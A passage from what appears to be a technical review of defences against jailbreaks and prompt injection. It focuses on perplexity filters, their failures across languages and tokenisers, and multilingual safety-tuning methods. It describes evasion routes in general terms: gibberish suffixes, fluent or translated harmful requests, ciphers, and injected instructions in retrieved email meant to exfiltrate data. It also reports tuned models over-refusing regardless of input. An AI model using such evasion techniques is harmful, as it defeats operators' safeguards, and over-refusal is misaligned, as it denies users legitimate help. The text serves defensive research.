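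Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose tracking entropy instead, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it sees that token. Their detector takes the typical entropy of the operator's system prompt as a baseline. It converts each user token's entropy into a standardised difference from that baseline, *Z*, and keeps a running total:

*W*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *W*<sub>t−1</sub> + *Z*<sub>t</sub>)

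A brief rise in entropy soon disappears from the total, but a sustained rise accumulates until it crosses a threshold. This method raised F1 to 0.82 on Llama 2 7B. It still relies on a suffix that changes the statistics of the text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that harmful requests without a suffix have much the same entropy as harmless ones.

### The Gemini test

Shi and colleagues tested the filter against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model retrieves for a user, such as an email. The hidden instructions were meant to make Gemini send the attacker private data. This differs from a jailbreak, but in both cases the filter has to find hostile text among harmless text.

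The tests used one attack method that produced gibberish strings and two in which language models wrote readable instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter detected 75% of the gibberish attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the readable attacks on either model.

On Gemini 2.0, the researchers reported the success rate of the best attack string from each method. The filter, again set to a 1% false positive rate, barely changed the results for two of the three methods:

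| Attack method | Success without a defence | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (gibberish) | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| TAP (readable) | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The gibberish result is consistent with the earlier detection rates because an attacker needs only one string that passes and can reuse it against many users. If a filter catches three quarters of an attacker's strings, the attacker can still use any of the remaining quarter.

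Shi and colleagues also let the attackers optimise their strings with the filter in place. Success rose to 75.0% for Actor Critic but fell to 68.0% for Beam Search and 62.4% for TAP. The researchers suspect that defences sometimes give the optimiser poor feedback without making the model much safer. An attacker could avoid this by preparing the string on an undefended model, as in the table.

### Jailbreaks written by people

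Handwritten jailbreaks typically use role-play, invented scenarios or lists of rules, all in normal sentences. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 such prompts in their test set. Wang and colleagues' filter also missed other fluent attacks, passing every prompt from the eight attack types other than GCG, including 315 harmful requests in Bengali. Across all nine types, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B was 23.7% without the filter and 23.9% with it.

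NVIDIA's toolkit has a second rule that can catch some of these prompts. It works in the opposite direction, dividing a prompt's length by its perplexity and flagging high values, which belong to long, predictable texts. At the default threshold, it caught 31.19% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of other prompts. At those rates, if 0.1% of prompts were jailbreaks, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. The rule mainly detects a style of writing that jailbreaks share with detailed instructions, and NVIDIA found many such instructions among the false positives.

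In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences on newer models, using 100 jailbreak prompts collected from more than 40 public sources and supplemented with some of their own. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, and applied a perplexity filter with 10-token windows at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the resulting 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

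The number of records makes the test look larger than it was, because the same 100 prompts appear 30 times each. A filter that caught 3% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of missing all 100. The audit also describes its detector only briefly, as based on a "token-ratio", so its five thresholds can't be compared with Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000. Still, the result agrees with the earlier tests on human-written jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues attribute the result to using the filter against the wrong kind of attack, since its developers designed it for statistically unusual strings.

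A perplexity filter detects unnatural text, not harmful intent, so a high score can justify a closer check, but a low score doesn't justify skipping one. Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose saving guard calls by having a guard read only the prompts that their entropy detector flags. In their test, this cut guard calls by 17% to 22% with little loss of detection. But on a service that also receives plainly worded harmful requests, many of those requests would never reach the guard.

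## Why perplexity filters fail on low-resource languages

A perplexity filter blocks text that its scoring model predicts poorly, whether or not the text is harmful. If the model predicts a whole language poorly, ordinary sentences in that language can score as high as gibberish, and the filter blocks harmless users. Even when the model predicts the language well, the filter passes fluent harmful requests because they score as low as any other sentence.

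The way the scoring model splits text into tokens can also give a language that the model handles poorly a lower perplexity than English.

### How splitting text into tokens changes the score

Perplexity averages surprise over tokens, so the same total surprise gives a lower score when it is spread over more of them. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of strings that were common in its training data. It usually keeps a frequent English word as one token, but it breaks words from a rarer language into fragments and can break an unfamiliar script into single bytes.

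For example, an English sentence of 10 tokens might have a total surprise of 35 nats (units based on natural logarithms), which averages 3.5 nats per token and gives a perplexity of 33. A harmless sentence in a language that the model predicts poorly might total 120 nats. Its perplexity would be 403 if the tokenizer split it into 20 fragments, but 7 if it split it into 60 byte-sized tokens. A filter with a threshold of 400, one of two that Alon and Kamfonas tested, would block the 20-token version and pass the 60-token version.

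The last column of the table shows what happens when an attacker adds a 20-token gibberish suffix whose own perplexity is 5,000.

| Illustrative sentence | Total surprise (nats) | Tokens | Perplexity | Perplexity with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35 | 10 | 33 | 939 |
| Poorly predicted language, in fragments | 120 | 20 | 403 | 1,420 |
| Poorly predicted language, in bytes | 120 | 60 | 7 | 38 |

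The suffix raises the perplexity of the English prompt to well above 400, but that of the byte-split prompt to only 38. A filter that scores the whole prompt therefore misses the kind of attack it was designed to catch, though one that scores the prompt in windows would still find it.

Byte-sized tokens tend to have low perplexity because many of them are easy to guess. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, each Bengali letter takes three bytes. The first byte is always the same and the second has only two possible values, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the third. If a model gives the three bytes probabilities of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.05, the letter has a perplexity of 25 as a single token but only 2.9 as three tokens. A model can reach that lower score by learning how computers store Bengali, without learning much of the language.

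### What researchers have measured

*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, found this effect in real models. It scored the same translated sentences in English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian. BLOOM, a multilingual open model, had the lowest perplexity on Russian of the four, even though its training data contained little Russian. Adding up the surprise in each sentence, instead of averaging it over tokens, gave a ranking that matched the amount of training text in each language.

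The same study compared 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. The more tokens a tokeniser produced, the lower the perplexity, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Each model was trained only on the language it was tested on, so the tokeniser can distort scores even when the model was trained on the language in question.

These results suggest that script affects whether a filter tends to raise false alarms or miss attacks. Swahili and isiZulu use the Latin alphabet, so a tokeniser built mainly for English can split them into fragments of several letters, and their perplexity may be high. A language in a script that the tokeniser hardly covers is more likely to have low perplexity. Newer tokenisers have larger vocabularies that cover more scripts, so switching to a newer scoring model could turn missed attacks in a language into false alarms.

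All the harmful Bengali requests passed Wang and colleagues' filter, which is consistent with the low perplexity scores. The filter's scoring model, Llama 2 7B, was trained mostly on English text, so the requests probably didn't pass because it knew Bengali well. Splitting the Bengali text into very small tokens may have lowered the scores, although the researchers' threshold was high and might have let the requests through anyway.

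There is less direct evidence about harmless users. Alon and Kamfonas saw high perplexity scores for short prompts with non-English words, but they used only GPT-2 to score them and did not report results by language. Short prompts also give a model little context for predicting the next token, so the high scores could be due to language, length or both.

Research on detecting machine-written text provides indirect evidence. In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) tested detectors on human and machine-written news in 18 languages. Two of the detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, use the probabilities that language models assign to a text. The table shows how much machine-written text each missed in ten of the languages.

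| Machine-written text missed (%) | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Spanish | 24.3 | 28.3 |
| German | 75.7 | 46.0 |
| Dutch | 93.3 | 55.0 |
| Czech | 100.0 | 73.3 |
| Hungarian | 100.0 | 68.3 |
| Greek | 99.7 | 85.7 |
| Russian | 100.0 | 38.3 |
| Arabic | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 50.8 | 68.1 |

La Cava and Tagarelli attribute the failures to non-Latin scripts and heavily accented Latin alphabets, which tokenisers break into smaller pieces. But Binoculars also missed 93% of machine-written Dutch, which has few accents, and did better in Chinese than in most other languages. The underlying language models' poor performance in these languages probably contributed too.

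Binoculars labels a text machine-written when its score is low, and it mislabeled at most 1.3% of human-written text in any language. In Arabic and Czech, then, nearly all text scored too high to count as machine-written. A jailbreak filter blocks prompts with high scores, so a similar shift would make it block harmless ones. The comparison is loose because Binoculars divides one measure of surprise by another instead of using plain perplexity.

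No study appears to have measured the false positive rate of a jailbreak perplexity filter language by language. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, compared their multilingual detector with 14 others in 11 languages, but none of the 14 was a perplexity filter. Alshaalan and Rodrigues took half of their harmless prompts from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and they advise operators to audit false positives across languages. But they chose their sample to match the perplexity of readable attacks, so it can't show how often a filter would block ordinary multilingual users, which operators have to measure on their own traffic.

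### Setting a threshold for each language

The simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each language, which avoids comparing perplexities across languages. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) treat perplexities as comparable only within one language and with one fixed tokeniser. As in English, the operator can set each threshold to flag, say, 1% of harmless prompts.

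A filter set to the same false positive rate in every language can still catch fewer attacks in some of them. In the illustration, harmless byte-split sentences score around 7, so a threshold of 20 might flag very few of them and still catch the prompt with the suffix, which scores 38. Where harmless sentences score around 400, the threshold might have to rise to 2,000, and the filter would miss the prompt with the suffix, which scores 1,420. Testers can measure this difference by adding known gibberish suffixes to prompts in each language and calculating the filter's recall.

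Even well-resourced languages may need their own thresholds, because grammar affects how predictable the next token is. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) counted how many different word fragments appear next to each fragment in translated proceedings of the European Parliament. Their measure was about 7 for Finnish, which builds long words from many parts, and 2 for English. They suggest that perplexity rises when there are more possible continuations and their probabilities are more equal.

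Thresholds should also depend on script. A tokeniser splits romanised Bengali differently from Bengali script, so a threshold set on one doesn't suit the other. Mixed-language messages also need their own sample for setting a threshold.

Separate thresholds also make the filter depend on language identification, which has the same weaknesses here as in translation pipelines. If the identifier labels a Shona message as English, the filter applies the English threshold and may block it. An attacker's gibberish could also change the label. Using the language of the user's earlier messages would reduce both problems, but a new user has none.

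La Cava and Tagarelli's own detector compares a text's perplexity with that of a shuffled copy, so each text serves as its own baseline and may not need a language label. The detector missed 8.7% of machine-written text on average across the 18 languages, compared with 82.3% for Binoculars, although it missed 51.3% in Slovenian. A jailbreak filter could use the same comparison, because shuffling should disrupt a fluent sentence more than gibberish. But if the scoring model handles the language poorly, shuffling an ordinary sentence may change its perplexity very little, and the filter could mistake the sentence for gibberish.

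### Using a multilingual scoring model

A scoring model trained on more languages should predict ordinary sentences better and so raise fewer false alarms. An operator that scores prompts with the protected model may already get much of this benefit, since modern assistants handle many more languages than GPT-2.

A small separate model has less room for extra languages. Chang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on different mixtures of text and measured performance in 252 languages. For low-resource languages, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the language itself. Languages with similar grammar helped most. Performance in high-resource languages consistently fell, in some cases as much as if they had lost over 85% of their training text. Very large amounts of added text began to hurt low-resource languages too.

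The likely cause is limited capacity, since the largest of these models had only 45 million parameters. Larger models can handle more languages, but a filter that runs on every prompt needs to be fast. An operator may therefore do better with a separate small model for each group of related languages. Another option is to use single-language models, which the Goldfish collection provides for 350 languages. Each additional model takes memory and needs its own thresholds.

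The operator can find out which languages a scoring model predicts poorly by running it on the same professionally translated sentences in each language and comparing the total surprisal (negative log-probability). *Apples to Apples?* recommends this measure because it doesn't depend directly on the number of tokens. Comparisons were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer but became stable at around 500.

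Poelman and colleagues doubt that even this comparison is fair, because two correct translations of a sentence can have different probabilities. *Apples to Apples?* tested this with two independent German translations of the same English news text, and the English text had less total surprise than either translation. That supports the method for one pair of well-resourced languages. For other pairs, the totals are a rough guide to where false alarms are likely. A live filter can't use these totals to judge a prompt, because users don't supply their messages in several languages.

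A better scoring model corrects only one of the filter's mistakes, the blocking of harmless users.

### Measuring surprise per character or per byte

Dividing total surprise by the number of characters removes the direct effect of how many tokens the tokeniser produces. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces this idea to 1951, when Claude Shannon measured the unpredictability of English in bits per letter.

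Suppose the English sentence in the illustration has 40 characters and the sentence in the poorly predicted language has 45. The English sentence then scores 0.9 nats per character, and the other scores 2.7 whether the tokeniser splits it into 20 tokens or 60. Scoring per character removes the contradiction between the two tokenisations, but the harmless sentence still scores three times as high as the English one.

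Scores per character are also hard to compare across writing systems. Chinese puts more meaning into each character, so a Chinese translation of the English sentence might have only 12 characters. If the model predicted it as well as the English, its 35 nats would come to 2.9 nats per character, slightly more than for the language the model hardly knows. *Apples to Apples?* found this bias in BLOOM. Chinese had the second-largest share of its training text among the four languages, but ranked last by surprise per character and per byte.

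Measuring surprise per byte can also hide poor predictions. Khmer characters typically take three bytes each, so a 45-character sentence takes about 135 bytes. If its total surprise were 120 nats, like the other sentence's, it would score about 0.9 nats per byte, the same as English. Across the 50 small models, languages with more bytes tended to have lower surprise per byte (rank correlation −0.94).

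Counting bytes also does not make scores from different models fully comparable. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* cites Magnusson and colleagues' conclusion that counting bytes only partly corrects for differences in vocabulary. An operator who uses either measure still needs a threshold for each language and script, and has to reset these thresholds after changing the scoring model.

### Using n-gram perplexity

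An n-gram model predicts each token from the few before it, using counts of how often they occur together in a large collection of text. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) built one that counts pairs of tokens in a trillion tokens from Dolma, a mostly English collection. Looking up the counts doesn't require a graphics processor, and the operator can see which pairs raised a prompt's score.

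Their filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and blocks the prompt if any window has a perplexity of 38,276 or more. They chose this threshold to pass 99.9% of ordinary text from the same kinds of sources. In a language with little text in those sources, many more harmless prompts could exceed it. A Swahili word might consist of fragments that are common in English but rarely occur together. If one fragment appeared a million times in the collection but never directly before the next one, the model would give that pair a probability of about one in a million. A few such pairs could push a window over the threshold.

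If the tokeniser splits a script into bytes, the same byte pairs would recur often, so the perplexity score could be low. The n-gram model uses Llama 2's tokeniser and can make both mistakes in the illustration.

The operator could count word pairs separately for each language, which takes far less computing power than training a neural model. But low-resource languages have little text to count from, so correct pairs will be missing. The problem is worst in languages that build long words from many parts.

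N-gram scores are also a poor substitute for a neural model's perplexity. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that processes scanned books in many languages, tested them as a low-compute estimate of the perplexity of Qwen3 models. The scores helped identify extremely high perplexity but otherwise did not correlate with it. They may therefore be enough to find obvious gibberish, but they can't reproduce a neural model's finer distinctions.

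Attackers can adapt to this filter. When Boreiko and colleagues restricted a suffix-building attack to common pairs, its average success rate across ten models fell only from 89% to 82%.

### Counting characters per token

A filter can also leave out the scoring model and use only the tokeniser. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, divide the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. They aim to catch text disguised with a cipher or another encoding, which some models can read even when a safety filter can't. In their example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple cipher replaces each letter with another, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

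The researchers applied five kinds of disguise to about 20,000 English prompts. They separated disguised from ordinary prompts with more than 99% accuracy, using thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser. They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts, so accuracy on new ones may be a little lower. Perplexity alone did not separate the two groups clearly. That fits the illustration, because a disguise splits text into more tokens and also makes it less predictable.

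The method works for English because English tokens are long. In the illustration, the English sentence has 4 characters per token, while the two versions of the harmless sentence in the other language have 2.25 and 0.75. A filter using any of the published thresholds would flag both versions as disguised.

Zychlinski and Kainan's filter mistook Chinese and Arabic, the only other languages they tested, for disguised English. To fix this, they added GPT-2's tokeniser, which handles text outside the Latin alphabet badly. For example, it splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six tokens. When the program converts each token back to text separately, the pieces add up to more characters than the original. The two lengths are equal for ordinary Latin text, so the filter can use a mismatch to recognise Chinese and Arabic.

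The second tokeniser identifies the type of script but can't detect whether the text is disguised. Zychlinski and Kainan leave ciphers in Chinese and Arabic out of their study, citing a lack of evidence that such attacks work. The check also doesn't help with low-resource languages written in plain Latin letters, such as Swahili and isiZulu. The filter would treat them as ordinary Latin text and apply the English threshold. An operator would need to measure characters per token on harmless prompts in each of these languages before using the method.

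### Why no repair detects a fluent harmful request

All these repairs try to separate ordinary from unusual text more fairly across languages. A harmful request in correct, everyday Swahili is ordinary by any of these measures, because its words, word pairs and number of characters per token are all normal for Swahili.

A single word can make a harmless request harmful. If an attacker replaces one token in the illustrative English sentence with another that is a tenth as likely, total surprise rises by 2.3 nats and perplexity from 33 to 42. Many harmless sentences contain a rarer word than that. The harmful word might also be more predictable than the one it replaces, which would lower perplexity.

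Even a perfect scoring model could not reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because it would measure only how often people write a given sentence. Most rare requests are harmless, and some harmful ones are common. A defence needs examples of harm or a written definition of it to tell them apart, and a perplexity filter uses neither.

Clumsy machine translation could make some attacks less predictable, so a sensitive filter might catch a few of them. It would also catch harmless users who write in a second language, make spelling mistakes or rely on the same translation software. An attacker could get past it with a better translation.

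An operator can still use a perplexity filter against gibberish suffixes in languages where tests show acceptable recall and false positive rates. In other languages, turning the filter off is safer than applying the English threshold.

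## Tuning the protected model on multilingual attacks

Adversarial tuning trains the protected model to refuse harmful requests, whereas translation pipelines and perplexity filters leave the model unchanged. Tuning can stop the fluent harmful requests that a perplexity filter lets through, and it needs no translator once the model is in use. But any damage it does to ordinary answers lasts until someone retrains the model.

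### How to tune a model

The operator collects harmful and harmless prompts, ideally in pairs that share most of their wording. The operator then translates them into the chosen languages or has a language model write new ones. The target answer is a refusal for each harmful prompt and a helpful answer for each harmless one. After training, the operator tests the model in the training languages and in some languages deliberately left out.

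As in testing, each language needs its own harmless prompts, or the model may learn to refuse everything in that language.

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of training, raises the probability of the target answer *y* to the prompt *x* by minimising −log *P*(*y* | *x*). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two answers to each prompt, a safe one *y*⁺ and an unsafe one *y*⁻. In simplified form, it minimises:

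−log σ(log *P*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *P*(*y*⁻ | *x*))

Here σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the safe answer over the unsafe one.

### Generating new attacks during training

Ordinary safety tuning uses a fixed set of prompts. Adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, creates new attacks against the current version of the model at every training step, so the model keeps training on attacks that still work on it.

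Jain and colleagues found this impractical for text. An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts and needs fewer than ten calculations to find changes that fool the classifier. Text consists of separate tokens, so an optimiser has to try many replacements. Finding a single adversarial suffix took thousands of model evaluations, and sometimes hours on several graphics processors.

The researchers therefore tried an approximation, using attack prompts written by people. A model trained only on harmful prompts soon refused everything, so they mixed the attacks into ordinary instruction data at a rate of 20%. After 500 training steps, the attack success rate on Alpaca, a small model from 2023, fell from 95% to 89% for plain harmful requests. With an adversarial suffix, it fell only from 96% to 95%. They then tried training the model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals.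 This model replied to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm", and with fewer harmful prompts in the mix it repeated a single token.

These difficulties matter less for fluent requests in other languages, because the attack is a translation that the operator can easily produce before training starts. None of the four multilingual tuning methods in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of defences generates new attacks during training.

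### Early multilingual tuning

In 2023, Deng and colleagues proposed Self-Defence, in which the model produces its own training data. It writes a safe answer to a harmful English prompt and translates both into other languages. This needs no human translators, but the data is likely to be worst in the languages where the model is weakest. In 2024, Jie Li and colleagues instead translated existing English safety data and fine-tuned a model on it. Jiang and colleagues report that this greatly improved the model's defences without affecting its ordinary performance.

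Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) later found a much larger loss of ability on one model. In *English as Defense Proxy*, they re-ran both methods on Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B to compare them with their own method, E-Proxy. They measured attack success rate on MultiJail and ability on multiple-choice exam questions. The figures in the table come from this re-run, not from the original studies.

| | Llama 3: attack success, all languages (%) | Llama 3: attack success, low-resource (%) | Llama 3: exam, English (%) | Llama 3: exam, other languages (%) | DeepSeek: attack success, all languages (%) | DeepSeek: attack success, low-resource (%) | DeepSeek: exam, English (%) | DeepSeek: exam, other languages (%) |
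|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 10.9 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 47.0 | 22.4 | 29.7 | 47.0 | 31.6 |
| Self-Defence | 7.87 | 16.4 | 54.0 | 32.5 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 31.6 |
| Translated safety data | 1.05 | 2.01 | 56.0 | 25.2 | 2.16 | 4.02 | 48.0 | 30.0 |
| Translated safety data and general data | 2.73 | 6.88 | 53.0 | 10.1 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 48.0 | 29.5 |
| E-Proxy | 0.22 | 0.11 | 61.0 | 44.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 48.0 | 30.6 |

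Self-Defence halved the attack success rate on DeepSeek but reduced it by only about a quarter on Llama 3. Tuning on translated safety data was far more effective on both models, but it lowered Llama 3's exam score in languages other than English from 47.0% to 25.2%, about the same as guessing among four options.

Adding general instruction data, the usual remedy for lost ability, lowered Llama 3's score further, to 10.1%. This is well below the level of guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues attribute the damage from translated safety data to over-refusal, saying the model learned to refuse regardless of the input. DeepSeek lost little, but its untuned score outside English was already close to guessing.

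The English exam had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The exam in other languages had 1,710, so the large drops in Llama 3's score are much more certain.

### Using English as a proxy

E-Proxy is based on an experiment that varied the language of the prompt and the answer separately. When both were in a low-resource language, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 18.8% of the time. The rate fell to 13.0% when only the prompt was in English, and to 2.9% when only the answer was in English. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, with rates of 28.0%, 27.1% and 4.1% in the same order.

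The language of the answer therefore mattered more than the language of the request. This supports the view that models often recognise harm in low-resource languages but fail to refuse. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* disputes that view, because it found that models' internal activations separate harmful from harmless prompts less well in these languages than in English. Models could have both problems, since a model that understands an English request may still fail to refuse when it has to answer in Javanese.

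E-Proxy therefore keeps the harmful prompts in English and trains the model to refuse in other languages. Each training example has the form:

(*p*<sub>l</sub> ⊕ *x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)

Here *x* is the harmful English prompt, *p*<sub>l</sub> is an instruction such as "Please answer in Javanese", ⊕ joins the two, and *y*<sub>l</sub> is a fixed refusal in that language. Each language needs only one translated refusal, which a speaker can easily check. The researchers combined 50 AdvBench prompts with ten languages to make 500 examples. They trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones.

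The tuned models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of MultiJail prompts, even though most of the prompts were not in English. After tuning, Llama 3 kept 94% of its exam score in other languages. Training it on translated prompts with English refusals instead lowered the score from 47.0% to 19.2%. In a simulation of a single training step, English prompts changed the model's weights less than translated ones did, which may explain why E-Proxy preserves more of the model's ability.

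A simpler option for operators who can't train the model is to instruct it to think and answer in English. This cut the attack success rate to 3.1% on untuned Llama 3 and 9.3% on untuned DeepSeek, but users who don't read English couldn't use the answers.

E-Proxy could cause over-refusal that the exam wouldn't detect. If every training prompt that begins "Please answer in Javanese" is paired with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests that begin the same way. An operator should add harmless requests with the same instruction to the training data, paired with helpful answers in Javanese, then test the model on other requests of this kind.

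### Learning a safety prompt without changing the weights

Many operators place a written safety prompt before each user's message, telling the model to avoid harmful content. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns such a prompt into vectors, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens, and trains them while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The resulting soft safety prompt no longer corresponds to particular words.

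The training data began as 100 harmful and 100 harmless English questions in matched pairs, which the researchers translated into Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish. The method, MCD, minimises the sum of four terms:

*L* = *L*<sub>h</sub> + *L*<sub>r</sub> + α*L*<sub>m</sub> + β*L*<sub>U</sub>

The harmfulness term *L*<sub>h</sub> pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless questions apart. The refusal term *L*<sub>r</sub> moves harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. *L*<sub>m</sub> is the distance between a question's representation in one language and its average representation in the others, and each language serves in turn as the central one. *L*<sub>U</sub> discourages unrelated changes. The weights α and β are both 0.001.

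The table gives average attack success rates across the five languages on 100 AdvBench requests. DRO is an earlier soft prompt method that trains in a single language.

| Attack success rate (%) | OpenChat 3.5 | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 68.2 | 80.8 | 17.4 | 17.8 |
| Written safety prompt | 28.4 | 59.4 | 18.2 | 4.0 |
| DRO | 28.0 | 26.6 | 24.6 | 5.4 |
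| MCD | 11.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

Of these options, MCD had the lowest rate of harmful answers on every model, but its advantage varied. On Llama 3, the written English prompt achieved most of the reduction without training, but on Qwen it didn't reduce the rate at all. Results in some languages were also worse than the averages. With MCD, OpenChat still gave harmful answers to 33% of the Greek requests.

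The cross-language term *L*<sub>m</sub> accounts for much of the benefit. On another set of 100 harmful requests, removing it raised OpenChat's average rate from 4.0% to 15.6%, and its rate in Irish from 4% to 33%.

The true rates of harmful answers outside English are probably higher than those measured. Llama Guard 2, the judge in these tests, recognised 89% of harmful English prompts in one of the test sets but only 63% of the Danish versions and 66% of the Greek ones. It is likely to miss harmful answers in those languages too.

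Mistral's score on AlpacaEval, measured against a stronger model's answers, fell from 29.6 to 25.2. AlpacaEval is in English, so the score doesn't measure how the soft prompt affects answers to harmless questions in Greek or Irish.

Larger models may need MCD in fewer languages. Without any safety prompt, Qwen2.5 14B gave harmful answers to at most 4% of AdvBench requests in four of the languages but to 59% in Irish. With a written safety prompt, the Irish rate rose to 64%. Li, Xu and colleagues give no MCD result for this model, and they warn that the method may work poorly on models with strong safeguards, or even harm them. It is therefore unclear whether MCD can fix a weakness in one language when a model is already safe in most others.

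### Aligning representations across languages

If a Swahili request and its English translation produced the same internal representation, English safety training should apply to both. The connection between such representations is currently weak, as Oppong and colleagues found for four African languages. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) strengthen it by adding a multilingual consistency (MLC) loss to ordinary safety training.

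At each training step, the model receives the same prompt in several languages. For each version, the method passes the model's internal state at the last token through a small trained layer and scales the result to a length of one. It then stacks these vectors into a matrix and calculates its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ<sub>m</sub>, which measure how far the vectors spread along independent directions.

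With two languages, vectors at right angles have singular values of 1 and 1. At 60 degrees, the values are 1.22 and 0.71. When the vectors point the same way, they are 1.41 and 0. Making σ₁ as dominant as possible therefore pulls the languages together, and the loss for each prompt does this:

*L*<sub>cons</sub> = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(σ<sub>j</sub>/τ)]

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between the values. The full objective is *L*<sub>align</sub> + λ*L*<sub>cons</sub>, where *L*<sub>align</sub> is the ordinary safety training loss (here, DPO with English answers) and λ sets the weight of the new term, *L*<sub>cons</sub>. Only the prompts need translating, so nobody has to write or check answers in low-resource languages.

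The researchers used 2,835 training prompts in English, Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish, with GPT-4o as the translator. They compared MLC with English-only DPO and two multilingual methods. One is *MPO* (2025), which measures how strongly the model prefers safe to unsafe answers in its dominant language and trains it to show the same preference in its other languages. The other, SDRRL, trains the model on its own English answers and their translations.

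In the table, "safe answers" is the share of answers judged safe in the lowest-scoring of the ten training languages. The attack success rates are averages on MultiJail, and the exam consists of multiple-choice questions in several languages.

| Model and method | Safe answers, worst language (%) | Attack success, trained languages (%) | Attack success, untrained languages (%) | Multilingual exam (%) |
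|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | 6.1 | 17.3 | 8.1 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SDRRL | 57.2 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MPO | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English DPO | 7.2 | 10.5 | 3.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO with MLC | 91.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, untuned | 18.9 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SDRRL | 50.6 | 20.2 | 28.9 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MPO | 42.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 51.1 |
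| Gemma 2 9B, English DPO | 16.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO with MLC | 95.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 54.6 |

MLC had the best safety results on both models, but Bu and colleagues acknowledge that their training data may have made some baselines perform worse than in the original studies.

The share of safe answers probably exaggerates both the original danger and the improvement. After MPO training, only 4.4% of Qwen's Swahili answers counted as safe, yet its Swahili attack success rate on MultiJail was 0.3%. The MultiJail judge could label an answer "invalid" if it was irrelevant or not a natural sentence. The judge that measured the share of safe answers had no such label and graded partly on helpfulness, so it may have counted incoherent Swahili as unsafe when the MultiJail judge did not. MultiJail is the better guide to harm, and MLC cut Qwen's Swahili attack success rate on it from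 30.8% to 0.6%.

Neither judge checked whether the model replied in the user's language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tests should measure this alongside attack success. It also found that forcing a smaller model to reply in the prompt's language could make it less safe. An operator using MLC should check the language of replies, because training a model to treat Swahili prompts more like English ones could also lead it to answer them in English.

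Applying the MLC loss to the model's final layer improved safety the most, but applying it to middle layers better preserved exam scores in languages other than English.

### Languages left out of training

MLC provides the strongest evidence that protection can spread to languages absent from the training data. MultiJail includes five such languages: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. With MLC, Qwen's average attack success rate in them fell from 8.1% to 0.5%. English DPO alone lowered it to 3.6%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on multilingual training. Javanese is the only one of the five classed as low-resource in MultiJail. Its rate fell from 10.2% to 4.1% with English DPO and to 0.3% with MLC.

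MCD also protected Qwen in two untrained languages, but less completely. Harmful answers to 315 MultiJail prompts fell from 36 to 16 in Italian and from 26 to 14 in Arabic. Both languages have plenty of text, so the result is weak evidence of how well MCD would work in a language with little text, such as Yoruba.

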